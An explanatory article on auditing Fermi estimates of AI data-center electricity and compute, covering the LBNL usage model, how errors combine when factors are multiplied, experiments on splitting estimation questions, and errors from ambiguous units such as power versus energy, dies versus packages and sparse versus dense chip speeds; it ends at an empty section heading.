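# How quick estimates about AI scaling go wrong, and how to audit them

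## What a quick estimate is and how chips turn into electricity use

A Fermi estimate is a quick estimate of an unknown quantity, made by splitting it into factors that are easy to guess or look up and then multiplying them. The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was good at it. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) policy use such estimates to work out how much electricity a cluster of chips consumes, how much computation went into training a model, or how many gigawatts AI will need by 2030. The arithmetic takes a few lines, and the accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the factors.

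Fermi made his best-known estimate on 16 July 1945 at the Trinity test in New Mexico, the first nuclear explosion. He stood about ten miles away. When the blast wave reached him, some 40 seconds after the flash, he dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet and watched how far the moving air carried them. In *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, he estimated that the paper moved about 2½ meters and that the explosion was equivalent to ten thousand tons of TNT, or 10 kilotons.

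Fermi never explained how he got from meters to kilotons. *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) reconstructs a route he could have taken. Theory suggests that the outward push of the blast was about 500 meters thick by the time it reached him, so a shift of 2½ meters means the air moved at up to 3.4 meters per second. A blast wave with that air speed, spread over a hemisphere ten miles in radius, carries about 1.5 kilotons of energy. According to a formula that physicists at Los Alamos had worked out by 1944, about 15% of a bomb's energy is still in the wave at that distance. Dividing 1.5 kilotons by 0.15 gives a total yield of 10 kilotons.

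The measured yield is higher. For *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) dissolved 13 samples of trinitite, the glass that the explosion made from desert sand, and measured the products of nuclear fission in them. They calculated a yield of 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2, compared with an earlier official figure of 21. Fermi's estimate of 10 kilotons was about 40% of the measured yield, which was close enough to show that the bomb had worked. Katz treats it as a lower bound because some of the bomb's energy left as radiation, which didn't move the paper.

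Fermi's estimate could easily have been worse. Numerical calculations in a Los Alamos report of 1947 imply that only about 1.6% of the energy remains in the blast wave at that distance. Katz calculates that with this factor in place of 15%, the same scraps of paper would have given about 90 kilotons. In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) got 9.1 kilotons from four more pieces of trinitite. This doesn't confirm Fermi's estimate, though the numbers are close, because it covers only the fission in the bomb's plutonium core and leaves out the uranium around it.

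### Why AI policy runs on estimates

A meter reading or a company's own log would be more accurate than any estimate, but outsiders seldom have either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training compute (the computation used to build a model) was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and new companies in the 2025 edition, but some developers did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ operations) and energy use (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) in 2024, but neither in 2025.

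Electricity figures for the whole industry are no better. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, says that no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centers use. It proposed an annual survey on 27 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would cover every US data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, and EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027. So far there have been only voluntary pilot studies, for which EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the region around Washington, DC. EIA would publish the survey results only in aggregate, so they would not show how much electricity one company's cluster uses.

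A bill in Congress would go further by requiring data center operators to disclose their energy and water use, and those that fail to do so could face fines of up to $1 million a day (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Planned data centers are harder to count than existing ones because many proposals are confidential and speculative (Sattler, 2026, *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*).

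Even careful public figures are therefore estimates. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) published a detailed set for the United States in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They worked largely from market research firms' data on equipment sales and asked industry experts about what the data did not cover.

### Units and terms

A watt is a unit of power, the rate of energy use. A watt-hour is a unit of energy, equal to one watt sustained for one hour. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million, a gigawatt (GW) a billion and a terawatt (TW) a trillion, and watt-hours take the same prefixes. Energy is power multiplied by time, so dividing energy by time gives average power. For example, Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity.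 Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of about 22 GW.

Computation has a similar pair of units with more confusing names. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures total computation, and FLOP/s measures how fast a machine does it. The 6 × 10²³ operations that AI21 Labs disclosed are a total. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 19 years to do them, and a thousand such chips would need about a week.

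Koomey and Masanet's *Understanding AI Energy Use* divides AI computation into two phases, training and inference. In training, a model learns from large datasets by adjusting its internal parameters. In inference, the trained model produces predictions or other output, such as an answer to a user's question. A single inference task takes far less computation than training, but inference goes on continuously, and Koomey and Masanet think it may become the larger source of energy demand.

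Both phases run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. In the data LBNL used, GPUs made up 73% of the AI chips shipped in 2024, and the rest were custom designs such as Google's. Each chip has a thermal design power (TDP), the maximum heat that its cooling must remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so people commonly use the TDP as the chip's rated power. The rated power of a server, the computer that houses the chips, is the maximum draw its maker specifies. Smith and colleagues note that this is generally the sum of its components' TDPs. A server's measured draw is the power it actually uses while doing a stated job.

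Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean that cooling and power distribution use no energy. LBNL estimates a PUE of 1.145 in 2024 for facilities that serve AI equipment, an overhead of 14.5%, while its average for all US data centers is 1.45. Applying the national average to an AI facility would therefore overstate its electricity use by about 27%.

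### The LBNL model, factor by factor

LBNL's model works from the bottom up. The researchers count machines, estimate how much power each kind draws, and add up the results. The count comes first:

Installed servers = last year's installed servers + shipments − retirements

LBNL has no direct count of retired servers, so it assumes that each kind of server lasts a fixed number of years. For servers with AI chips, it assumes five years, so a server shipped in 2024 leaves the count in 2029. Some industry accounts describe AI chips that last one to three years, while others describe chips still in use after more than five. Assuming four years instead of five would cut the number of AI servers in LBNL's 2030 projection from nearly 19 million to 16 million.

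Analysts have to estimate chip shipments too. They do this partly by estimating revenue from chip sales and dividing it by a modeled average price, so the first factor in the model contains a small Fermi estimate. Custom chips are especially hard to track, because the companies that design them rarely say how many they install. The data give only a worldwide total for these chips, and LBNL's main projection assumes they are all in the United States because there is no figure for how many are elsewhere. The researchers then sort the chips into servers, mostly with two, four or eight GPUs each, and arrive at 4.2 million servers with AI chips installed in 2024.

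The next factor is the power that each server draws, averaged over a year:

Average power = (operating power × share of time operating) + (idle power × remaining share of time)

Operating power and idle power are both fractions of the server's rated power. The second term is there because an idle server still draws electricity. If a hypothetical server draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle, and it works three quarters of the time, its average power is 6 kW plus 0.5 kW, or 6.5 kW.

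Energy follows from the count and the average:

Annual energy = servers × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

The made-up server would use about 57 megawatt-hours a year by itself, and about 65 with its share of cooling and other overhead at a PUE of 1.145. Smith and colleagues do this calculation for each category of server, and add storage and networking equipment before applying the PUE.

None of these steps is difficult. Separate factors make the estimate easier to check than a single guess, because a critic who doubts the five-year lifetime can change it, redo the calculation and see how much the answer changes.

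### A first number for 100,000 chips

Quick estimates usually keep the shape of this model and drop the middle. Suppose that a company runs 100,000 H100s. The H100 is a GPU made by Nvidia, and together with the closely related H200 it dominated GPU shipments in 2024. At eight chips to a server, that makes 12,500 servers. Suppose also that each server has a rated power of 10.2 kW. The number of servers is now fixed, so there are no shipments or retirements to work out, and the naive calculation puts rated power where average power should go:

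| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 12,500 servers × 10.2 kW | 127.5 MW |
| 127.5 MW × 8,760 hours | 1.12 TWh a year |
| 1.12 TWh × PUE of 1.145 | 1.28 TWh a year |

The answer is right only if every server runs at its maximum all year.

Estimates like this one tend to fail in four ways. People use the same name or unit for different quantities, so two figures in gigawatts may not describe the same thing. They mistake a machine's rated power for the power it actually draws. They leave out utilization, which counts hours of light use as if the machines were running at full load. And they repeat an upper bound, a value the forecaster does not expect the true figure to exceed, as if it were the forecast.

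## How errors combine when several guesses are multiplied

Every factor in the estimate for 100,000 chips could be wrong, and multiplying them carries each error into the result. The error in the result depends on how large the individual errors are and whether they are in the same direction.

### Errors as ratios

The best measure of an error in a product is the ratio between the estimate and the true value. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, divided the larger of the two numbers by the smaller. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 are both wrong by a factor of 5. In percentages, the first guess is 80% too low and the second is 400% too high. Percentages make low guesses look more accurate because a positive guess can never be more than 100% too low. By the ratio measure, Fermi's estimate of the Trinity yield was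 wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

Errors expressed as ratios also multiply, just as the factors do. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of two factors that are each 20% too high. Since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, the product is 44% too high. If one estimate is 1.2 times the true value and the other is the true value divided by 1.2, the product is exactly right.

With many factors it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The error in the log of the product is then the sum of the errors in the logs of the factors. If these errors are independent, some will usually be positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. Statisticians say that they add in quadrature, meaning that the typical size of the sum is the square root of the sum of the squares:

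ln F = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln fₙ)²]

Here f₁ to fₙ are the uncertainties of the individual guesses, and F is the uncertainty of their product. A guess is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 if there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between the guess divided by 1.5 and the guess multiplied by 1.5.

If six factors are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the natural log of 1.5 (0.405) times the square root of six is 0.993, so F is about 2.7. If the product of the guesses is 100 MW, the true value probably lies between 37 and 270 MW. Setting all six factors at their high end instead multiplies the original guess by 1.5⁶, or 11.4, which gives 1,140 MW. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the log scale, the chance that all six true values are at least that high is about 1 in 60,000. The chance of reaching at least 1,140 MW by any combination of errors,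 including one factor being far above its range, is about 1 in 140.

The formula also shows that better data helps most when it narrows the most uncertain guess. If five guesses are each uncertain by a factor of 1.1 and a sixth by a factor of 3, their product is uncertain by a factor of 3.06. Knowing the first five values exactly would reduce that only to 3.

### What breaks the cancellation

Errors that share a cause don't cancel. An analyst who expects too much demand for AI will probably overestimate both the number of chips and how heavily they are used. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* describes multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors, and the six-factor example shows the same effect. In the table, a correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means they always move together.

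| Correlation between each pair of errors | Combined uncertainty of six factors |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 11.4 |

Asking more people or machines doesn't remove an error they all share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is about this problem in AI models that make Fermi estimates. In one experiment, the models received different ways to split a question, such as working down from a national total or up from a single unit.

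Sometimes errors offset each other more than chance would suggest. Smith and colleagues found that recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 were up to half lower than those they had used in their previous report, while forecasts of revenue had risen. The drop comes partly from a change in what the forecasters count as one chip and partly from a shift to fewer, more powerful chips. An old forecast would therefore have too many chips and too little power for each, so correcting only the power would make the total less accurate.

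Errors that all go in the same direction distort a product more than errors that scatter both ways. Rated power and full utilization are maximums, so the true values can only be lower. Announced capacity is usually too high as well, because companies may build late or not at all. If these three inputs were too high by factors of 1.3, 1.25 and 1.4 (invented numbers), the answer would be about 2.3 times too high. On a log scale, the combined error grows in proportion to the number of factors when the errors all go one way, but only with the square root of that number when they are independent. Widening the range around the answer doesn't fix this, because the range still has the wrong center.

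### LBNL's scenarios for 2030

The LBNL model gives a real case of the difference between changing one factor and changing them all. The reference case, which uses the data that Smith and colleagues consider most informative, has US data centers using 649 TWh in 2030. The other scenarios change its assumptions:

| Change from the reference case | Use in 2030 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% fewer AI chips of all kinds | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
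| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| AI servers last four years, not five | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| AI servers doing inference work harder and draw more when idle | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
| Every factor at its lowest value | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
| Every factor at its highest value | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

Cutting AI chips by 15% lowers the total by only 11%, because the total is a sum that also includes conventional servers and storage, which the scenario doesn't change. The inference scenario has the largest effect, but it raises both assumed idle power, from 20% to 30% of rated power, and assumed utilization, from 20% to 30%.

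Smith and colleagues call the range from 521 to 843 TWh a "stress test" and think the factors are unlikely to all reach their extremes together. If the four single scenarios were independent errors of equal likelihood, adding them in quadrature would give a narrower range of roughly 560 to 780 TWh. This calculation leaves out two small adjustments, for training utilization and longer server lifetimes, that appear only in the combined cases. Smith and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios, so the chance that the outcome falls inside either range is unknown.

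The stress test is also too narrow, because it varies six assumptions and holds the rest fixed, including PUE and the power a server draws at full load. It never raises GPU shipments above the reference case and lowers them by only 15%, a small change compared with past revisions to shipment forecasts. The International Energy Agency's 2025 projection for 2030, which used a broadly similar method, was about 430 TWh, well below the bottom of LBNL's range. Smith and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how much such projections depend on shipments.

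### Experiments on splitting a question

All this assumes that people guess the parts better than they would guess the whole. Armstrong and colleagues tested that with 151 students at the Wharton School. They randomly assigned half the students to answer direct questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other half answered a series of smaller questions, such as how many people smoked and how many cigarettes they smoked a day, and the researchers multiplied the answers. The study used five problems and three groups of students, but one group did only three of the problems.

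Splitting gave a lower median error in 11 of the 13 comparisons, tied in one and was slightly worse in the other. It helped most with the quantities people knew least about. For tobacco, 64% of the direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting made almost no difference when students estimated the number of American families, which they already knew fairly well.

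MacGregor and Armstrong later found that splitting could do harm. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and gave them ten problems, again with some people answering directly and others answering in parts. These are the average error ratios (geometric means) for six of the problems:

| Quantity | True value | Direct | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US auto accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
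| Bushels of wheat grown in the world in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six problems with answers in the millions or billions, although two of those gains were small enough to be chance. It worsened the estimates for three of the four problems with small answers, though only the result for immigrants was statistically significant. The split version of that problem started from the US population, and the median guess for that was wrong by a factor of almost two. People's guesses for the parts also varied as much as their guesses for the whole, so splitting had replaced one hard question with several.

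MacGregor and Armstrong concluded from these results that splitting helps when the quantity is both very large and very uncertain, and when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Otherwise a direct guess is safer. The electricity use of a large cluster fits this rule, because few people have any intuition for it but chip counts and server specifications are often available. The rule also means that an analyst who can make a close comparison with a similar facility should use that instead of a split estimate. The participants in both experiments were guessing from memory, though, while an analyst can look up inputs such as the population of the United States.

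Later evidence supports splitting, but the effects are modest. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) put 240 people in Argentina into 60 groups of four to discuss estimation questions by text chat. They told half the groups to break each problem into parts and the other half to share and combine their first guesses. The groups that split the problem made errors that were smaller by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

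In a further experiment, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told 160 people to split questions into parts, with half working in groups and half alone. On the questions they worked through, error fell by 0.69 standard deviations for people in groups and 0.28 for people alone. Group members more often wrote things like "too much" about an intermediate number, so the researchers suggest that they were catching each other's mistakes. Some of the solo improvement may come from thinking for longer, because the experiment had no comparison group that spent the same time alone without splitting.

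The case for splitting an estimate into parts is weaker for forecasts of whether something will happen. Forecasters often list the steps an event requires, estimate a probability for each and multiply. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found few controlled tests of splitting in forecasting. They warned that it can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when making many judgments tires people. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students gave more accurate probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions when they reasoned through a related event. This is some support for splitting probabilities, but the experiments didn't test a long chain of steps.

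### Why multiplying best guesses can mislead

Even good guesses for every factor can give a misleading product if some of the factors have long tails, meaning the true value could be very far from the guess. The clearest example is the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the many extraterrestrial civilizations that simple estimates predict and the absence of any sign of them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this conflict comes from multiplying single best guesses.

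Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a probability of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each factor at random from its range, multiplying the nine draws and repeating this many times. The galaxy is empty in 21% of cases.

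The average number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations, but the median in the second is only about 9. Each factor can be at most twice its best guess but can also be ten or a hundred times smaller, and one tiny factor can make the whole product tiny. A few draws with thousands of civilizations keep the average at 100.

The real calculation uses the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a detectable civilization lasts. Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor a range based on their reading of the science. The average was 27 million civilizations in our galaxy and the median was 0.32, with a 52% chance that we are alone in it. Much of the gap between average and median comes from one factor, the probability that life begins on a suitable planet, which they treat as uncertain by about 200 powers of ten. For readers who find that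 excessive, they also recombined values that scientists had already published for each factor. This second method gives an average of 53 million, a median of 100 and a 30% chance that we are alone. The average exceeds the median by a smaller factor, but the result doesn't depend on ranges that Sandberg and colleagues chose themselves.

The average and median also differ in an electricity estimate, although its factors are uncertain by far less than 200 powers of ten. In the example of six factors that are each uncertain by 1.5, with independent errors that follow a bell curve on the log scale, multiplying the medians gives the median of the product, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Multiplying the averages gives the average of the product, which is about 1.6 times higher. Multiplying a median chip count by an average power per chip gives neither.

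## Names and units that mean more than one thing

Two people may use the same word or unit for different quantities. An estimate that confuses those quantities can be wrong by a factor of 2, 8 or 1,000, even if it involves no guesses and the arithmetic is correct.

### Power confused with energy

*The Compendium*, a text on extinction risk from AI, describes power consumption as the most likely obstacle to building larger models. It compares the electricity that data centers use to train modern AI with the yearly consumption of up to 1,000 average US households. The comparison could refer to power or to energy, and the two readings give very different numbers.

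An average US household uses about 10,800 kWh a year, or an average of 1.23 kW. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on a cluster of about 16,000 H100s. Allowing 1,500 W for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment, the cluster draws 24 MW, about as much as 19,000 households. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 MW, about as much as 120,000 households.

The energy of the training run depends on how much computation it took, which was about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in useful operations. This share is the model FLOP utilization (MFU). Since a watt is one joule per second, dividing power by speed gives the energy per operation:

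1,500 W ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) = 3.75 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP

Multiplying the energy per FLOP by 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives 1.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 42 GWh, which is what about 3,900 households use in a year. This is consistent with the figure of 19,000 households, because 16,000 chips at this speed would finish the run in 72 days, about a fifth of a year, and 3,900 is about a fifth of 19,000.

The figure of 1,000 households is roughly right for the energy of an older training run. People commonly estimate that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Counting only the chips, that run would use as much energy as 900 households use in a year if it ran on H100s, or 1,700 if it ran on the older A100s that OpenAI used. But energy is the wrong quantity for an argument about obstacles to scaling, because a local grid has to supply the full 24 or 150 MW at once, however long the run lasts.

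News reports also confuse power with energy. Sherwood News wrote that 10 GW could supply roughly 8 million homes "for a day". The number of homes is correct, but 10 GW is a rate, so it supplies them for as long as that rate is maintained. An amount of energy runs out, and 10 GWh would supply about 340,000 homes for a day.

### Wrong units and prefixes

In May 2025, NVIDIA argued on its technical blog for supplying server racks with electricity at 800 volts instead of 54. The post said that at 54 volts, a rack drawing 1 MW needs up to 200 kg of copper busbars, the thick bars that carry current inside it. In the next sentence, it said that the busbars for a 1 GW data center could need up to half a million tons of copper. AIwire (2025) repeated both sentences, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to boost AI server racks to megawatt scale* added that a single site would need nearly half of US annual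 copper output.

At 200 kg per megawatt, the total for a gigawatt is 200,000 kg, or 200 tons. A reader posted this calculation on NVIDIA's developer forum and noted that the published figure was 2,500 times too high. A reply suggested that the writer had meant half a million pounds, which is plausible because 200,000 kg is about 440,000 pounds. NVIDIA has since changed the figure to 200,000 kg, but the update note at the end of the post mentions only new suppliers and branding. Even the corrected number covers only the busbars in the racks, not all the copper a data center needs.

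In October 2019, a journalist from the news agency AFP asked the Shift Project, a French think tank, how much energy half an hour of online video uses. Efoui Hess and Geist (2020) explain in *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?* that a colleague worked out the answer on the spot, using a spreadsheet designed for global totals. The spreadsheet had 3 megabytes per second where it should have had 3 megabits. A byte is eight bits, so the answer of 1.6 kg of carbon dioxide was eight times too high. News outlets then reported that watching Netflix for 30 minutes emits as much as driving almost 4 miles.

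The International Energy Agency (IEA) fact-check *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020) identified the error, and the think tank cut its figure to 0.2 kg. Efoui Hess and Geist attribute 90% of the original discrepancy to this mistake. That is true if the discrepancy is measured in kilograms. In relative terms, the think tank's figure was 28 to 57 times the IEA's before the correction and still 4 to 7 times the IEA's after it. The IEA later lowered its estimate to 0.018 kg, which raised the ratio to 11. Correcting the unit did not change the think tank's energy figures, which by the IEA's analysis were about 35 times too high for data centers and 50 times too high for networks, but four times too low for viewers' devices.

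Hao (2025) corrected a thousandfold error in *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI. Hao had written that a proposed Google data center in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. Google's filing gave 169 liters per second, or 5.33 billion liters a year. Hao divided this by the residents' use in 2019, which a government document listed as 5.1 million liters. The document's figures were actually in cubic meters, and a cubic meter is 1,000 liters, so the correct ratio is 1.045 instead of 1,045.

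Masley (2025) had found the problem by dividing the 5.1 million liters among the residents, which gave each person 0.2 liters a day, about a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. Masley also objected that 169 liters per second was the most the site could legally draw, and put its normal use at about a quarter of that. In this calculation, Masley converted a million gallons a day to 1.77 billion liters a year, but the correct figure is about 1.4 billion. With either figure, the data center would add about 3% to demand on the regional water system.

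### What counts as one chip or one server

An H100 has one large piece of silicon, called a die. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, puts two dies in one package, so "one GPU" could mean the die or the package. Nvidia at first counted packages and named a rack with 72 of them the NVL72. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that in March 2025 Nvidia announced it would count dies instead, starting with the following generation, Rubin. A similar rack with 72 Rubin packages therefore became the NVL144. Nvidia reversed the decision in January 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), and that rack is now also called an NVL72.

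The name NVL144 is still used, but with a different meaning. Tom's Hardware uses it for a planned rack with 144 packages of Rubin Ultra, a later chip with four dies. Heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that Nvidia originally called that rack NVL576, after its 576 dies. An "NVL144" in a 2025 document may therefore have a quarter as many dies as one in a 2026 document.

Between Nvidia's two changes to what it counted as a GPU, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, counting each die as one GPU. Sun (2025), in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, repeated the number without explaining that it counted dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts it to 3 million packages of two dies each, which is the right number to compare with the 4 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold. Epoch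 AI separately estimates 2.5 million packages from revenue and prices. Multiplying Huang's 6 million by the power of a whole package would give twice the true total.

"Server" is also ambiguous. Smith and colleagues count each node (a separate computer) in a rack as one server, so an NVL72, which has 18 nodes with four GPUs each, adds 18 to LBNL's server count. Someone who took "server" to mean the whole rack and multiplied LBNL's count by a rack's power would get a total 18 times too high for this equipment.

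LBNL's shipment forecasts use another unit, which is part of the reason the number of chips forecast for 2030 fell while revenue forecasts rose. Nobody knows exactly what chips will look like in 2030, so IDC, the market research firm that sells the data, forecasts high-end GPUs in "B300-equivalents", where one unit is the amount of silicon in Nvidia's B300. A future chip with twice as much silicon counts as two. This works for LBNL because power use rises with silicon area. But multiplying the forecast by the rated power of a real 2030 chip would count the extra silicon twice.

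### Which gigawatt

A report of a "1 GW data center" could refer to any of these:

| Quantity | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| IT capacity | The most power the computing equipment can draw |
| Facility capacity | IT capacity plus cooling, lighting and electrical losses |
| Interconnection capacity | The maximum power the site asks the grid operator to be able to supply |
| Generating capacity | The maximum output of the power plants that serve the site |
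| Average power | The energy used in a year divided by 8,760 hours |

Epoch AI has data on 99 AI data centers with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW and a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW, which is 30% more. Epoch AI adds that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, which would be 12 to 16 GW if it means facility capacity. Someone could accurately describe the same sites with any of these numbers.

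Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts IT capacity to facility capacity by multiplying by a peak PUE, the overhead at the moment of highest demand. The default is about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. Both are higher than LBNL's figure of 1.145 for AI facilities, which is an average over the year. The 12,500 servers in the earlier example have a rated power of 127.5 MW, so their building would need a capacity of 153 MW with a peak PUE of 1.2, or 179 MW with 1.4. The annual average is right for estimating energy use, but electrical equipment sized with it would be too small.

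Cost estimates also depend on whether a gigawatt refers to server power or facility power. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At those rates, a 10 GW project costs $440 billion if the 10 GW refers to the servers and about $300 billion if it refers to the whole facility.

The difference is even larger at the grid connection. LBNL's reference case for 2030 has data centers drawing an average of 74 GW, which Smith and colleagues convert to 148 GW of interconnection capacity by assuming that sites use half of what they request. Neither number shows how many power plants the country needs to build. Some data centers may bypass the grid and generate their own electricity, with as much spare capacity as they think they need.

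### Peak speeds

A chip has several peak speeds, because it can do more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. The specifications that NVIDIA publishes for one Rubin GPU include these, in petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s):

| Number format | Peak speed |
| --- | --- |
| FP64 (64 bits) | 0.033 |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 4 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 17.5 |
| NVFP4 (4 bits), for training | 35 |
| NVFP4 (4 bits), for inference | 50 |

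The last speed is about 1,500 times the first. For a whole 100 MW site with 40,000 of these chips, NVIDIA lists 160 exaFLOP/s (1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s) in BF16 and 2 zettaFLOP/s (2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s) for NVFP4 inference, which is 12.5 times as high. The abbreviations are also easy to confuse, because NVIDIA writes "PFLOPS" for a speed, while many people write "FLOPs" for a total number of operations.

In its footnotes, NVIDIA labels the figure of 50 as sparse and those for NVFP4 training, FP8 and BF16 as dense. A dense speed is how fast the chip runs when it carries out every multiplication. The usual sparse speed applies when two of every four parameters are zero, so the chip can skip them. According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA advertised the H100's sparse speed for 16-bit numbers, 1,979 teraFLOP/s (10¹²), although the dense speed is 989 and nobody uses the sparse mode.

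Until recently, an analyst could get a chip's dense speed by halving the advertised one. Rubin is advertised at 50 petaFLOP/s, so halving gives 25, but its dense speed is 35. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains that Nvidia has replaced its old sparsity method and that the 50 is an "effective" speed.

In the Llama calculation, 40% of the dense peak is about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. Taking 40% of the sparse peak instead would double the assumed speed and halve the estimated energy, from 42 GWh to 21 GWh. If the analyst were instead estimating the amount of computation from only the number of chips and the length of the run, the same mistake would double the answer, which could put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold set in FLOP.

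### Where the boundary lies

Two accurate totals can differ because one includes more things. LBNL leaves out cryptocurrency mining, for example, so its total for US data centers isn't comparable with one that includes it. In its 2020 fact-check, the IEA put the world's data centers at about 200 TWh a year and the networks connecting them to users at about 250 TWh. A total for "the internet" covering both would therefore be more than twice the total for data centers, even without phones or televisions.

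The fact-check itself compares figures with different boundaries. According to the IEA, the Shift Project's corrected figures imply that Netflix streaming uses 94 TWh a year, 200 times the 0.45 TWh that Netflix reported. But the 94 TWh includes networks and viewers' devices, while Netflix's figure covers the electricity behind its own service, along with its offices and studios. The IEA's estimate of 0.077 kWh per hour of viewing, which includes networks and devices, works out at about 9.4 TWh for all Netflix viewing. On a like-for-like basis, the Shift Project's corrected figure was about 10 times too high. The remaining factor of about 20 came from the difference in what the figures cover.

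Hao made a second correction for a similar reason. The book had said AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had produced that estimate for withdrawals, meaning all the water taken from a source. Much of that water cools power plants and then flows back. Masley pointed out that the same researchers' estimate for consumption, the water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large.

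### Checking the units

The best protection is to write a full unit beside every number. "GPUs" and "gigawatts" are too vague for this. Better units are dies, packages, watts of facility power or dense 16-bit FLOP/s. When the numbers are multiplied or divided, the units cancel as they would in a fraction, and what is left has to be the unit of the answer:

200 kg per MW × 1,000 MW per GW = 200,000 kg per GW

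6 million dies ÷ 2 dies per package = 3 million packages

Multiplying 6 million dies by the watts used per package gives a result in watts times dies per package. The leftover "dies per package" shows that the calculation is missing a step.

Checking that units cancel doesn't catch a wrong unit in the source. Hao divided liters by liters, so the units canceled correctly. Converting the number into something familiar, as Masley did with liters per person, can catch such an error. Hackaday's *Size (and Units) Really Do Matter* does the same for copper: half a million tons is nearly 2% of the 28 million tons the world needs in a year, which is a lot for one data center's busbars. This kind of conversion also exposes the streaming error, because 3 megabytes per second is 10.8 gigabytes an hour, more than three times what a high-definition film takes.

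Comparisons like these usually expose large errors but rarely a factor of two, because 989 and 1,979 teraFLOP/s both look like reasonable speeds for a chip. An analyst has to read the footnotes in the specifications to tell which figure is for dense operations.

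## Rated power and the power actually drawn

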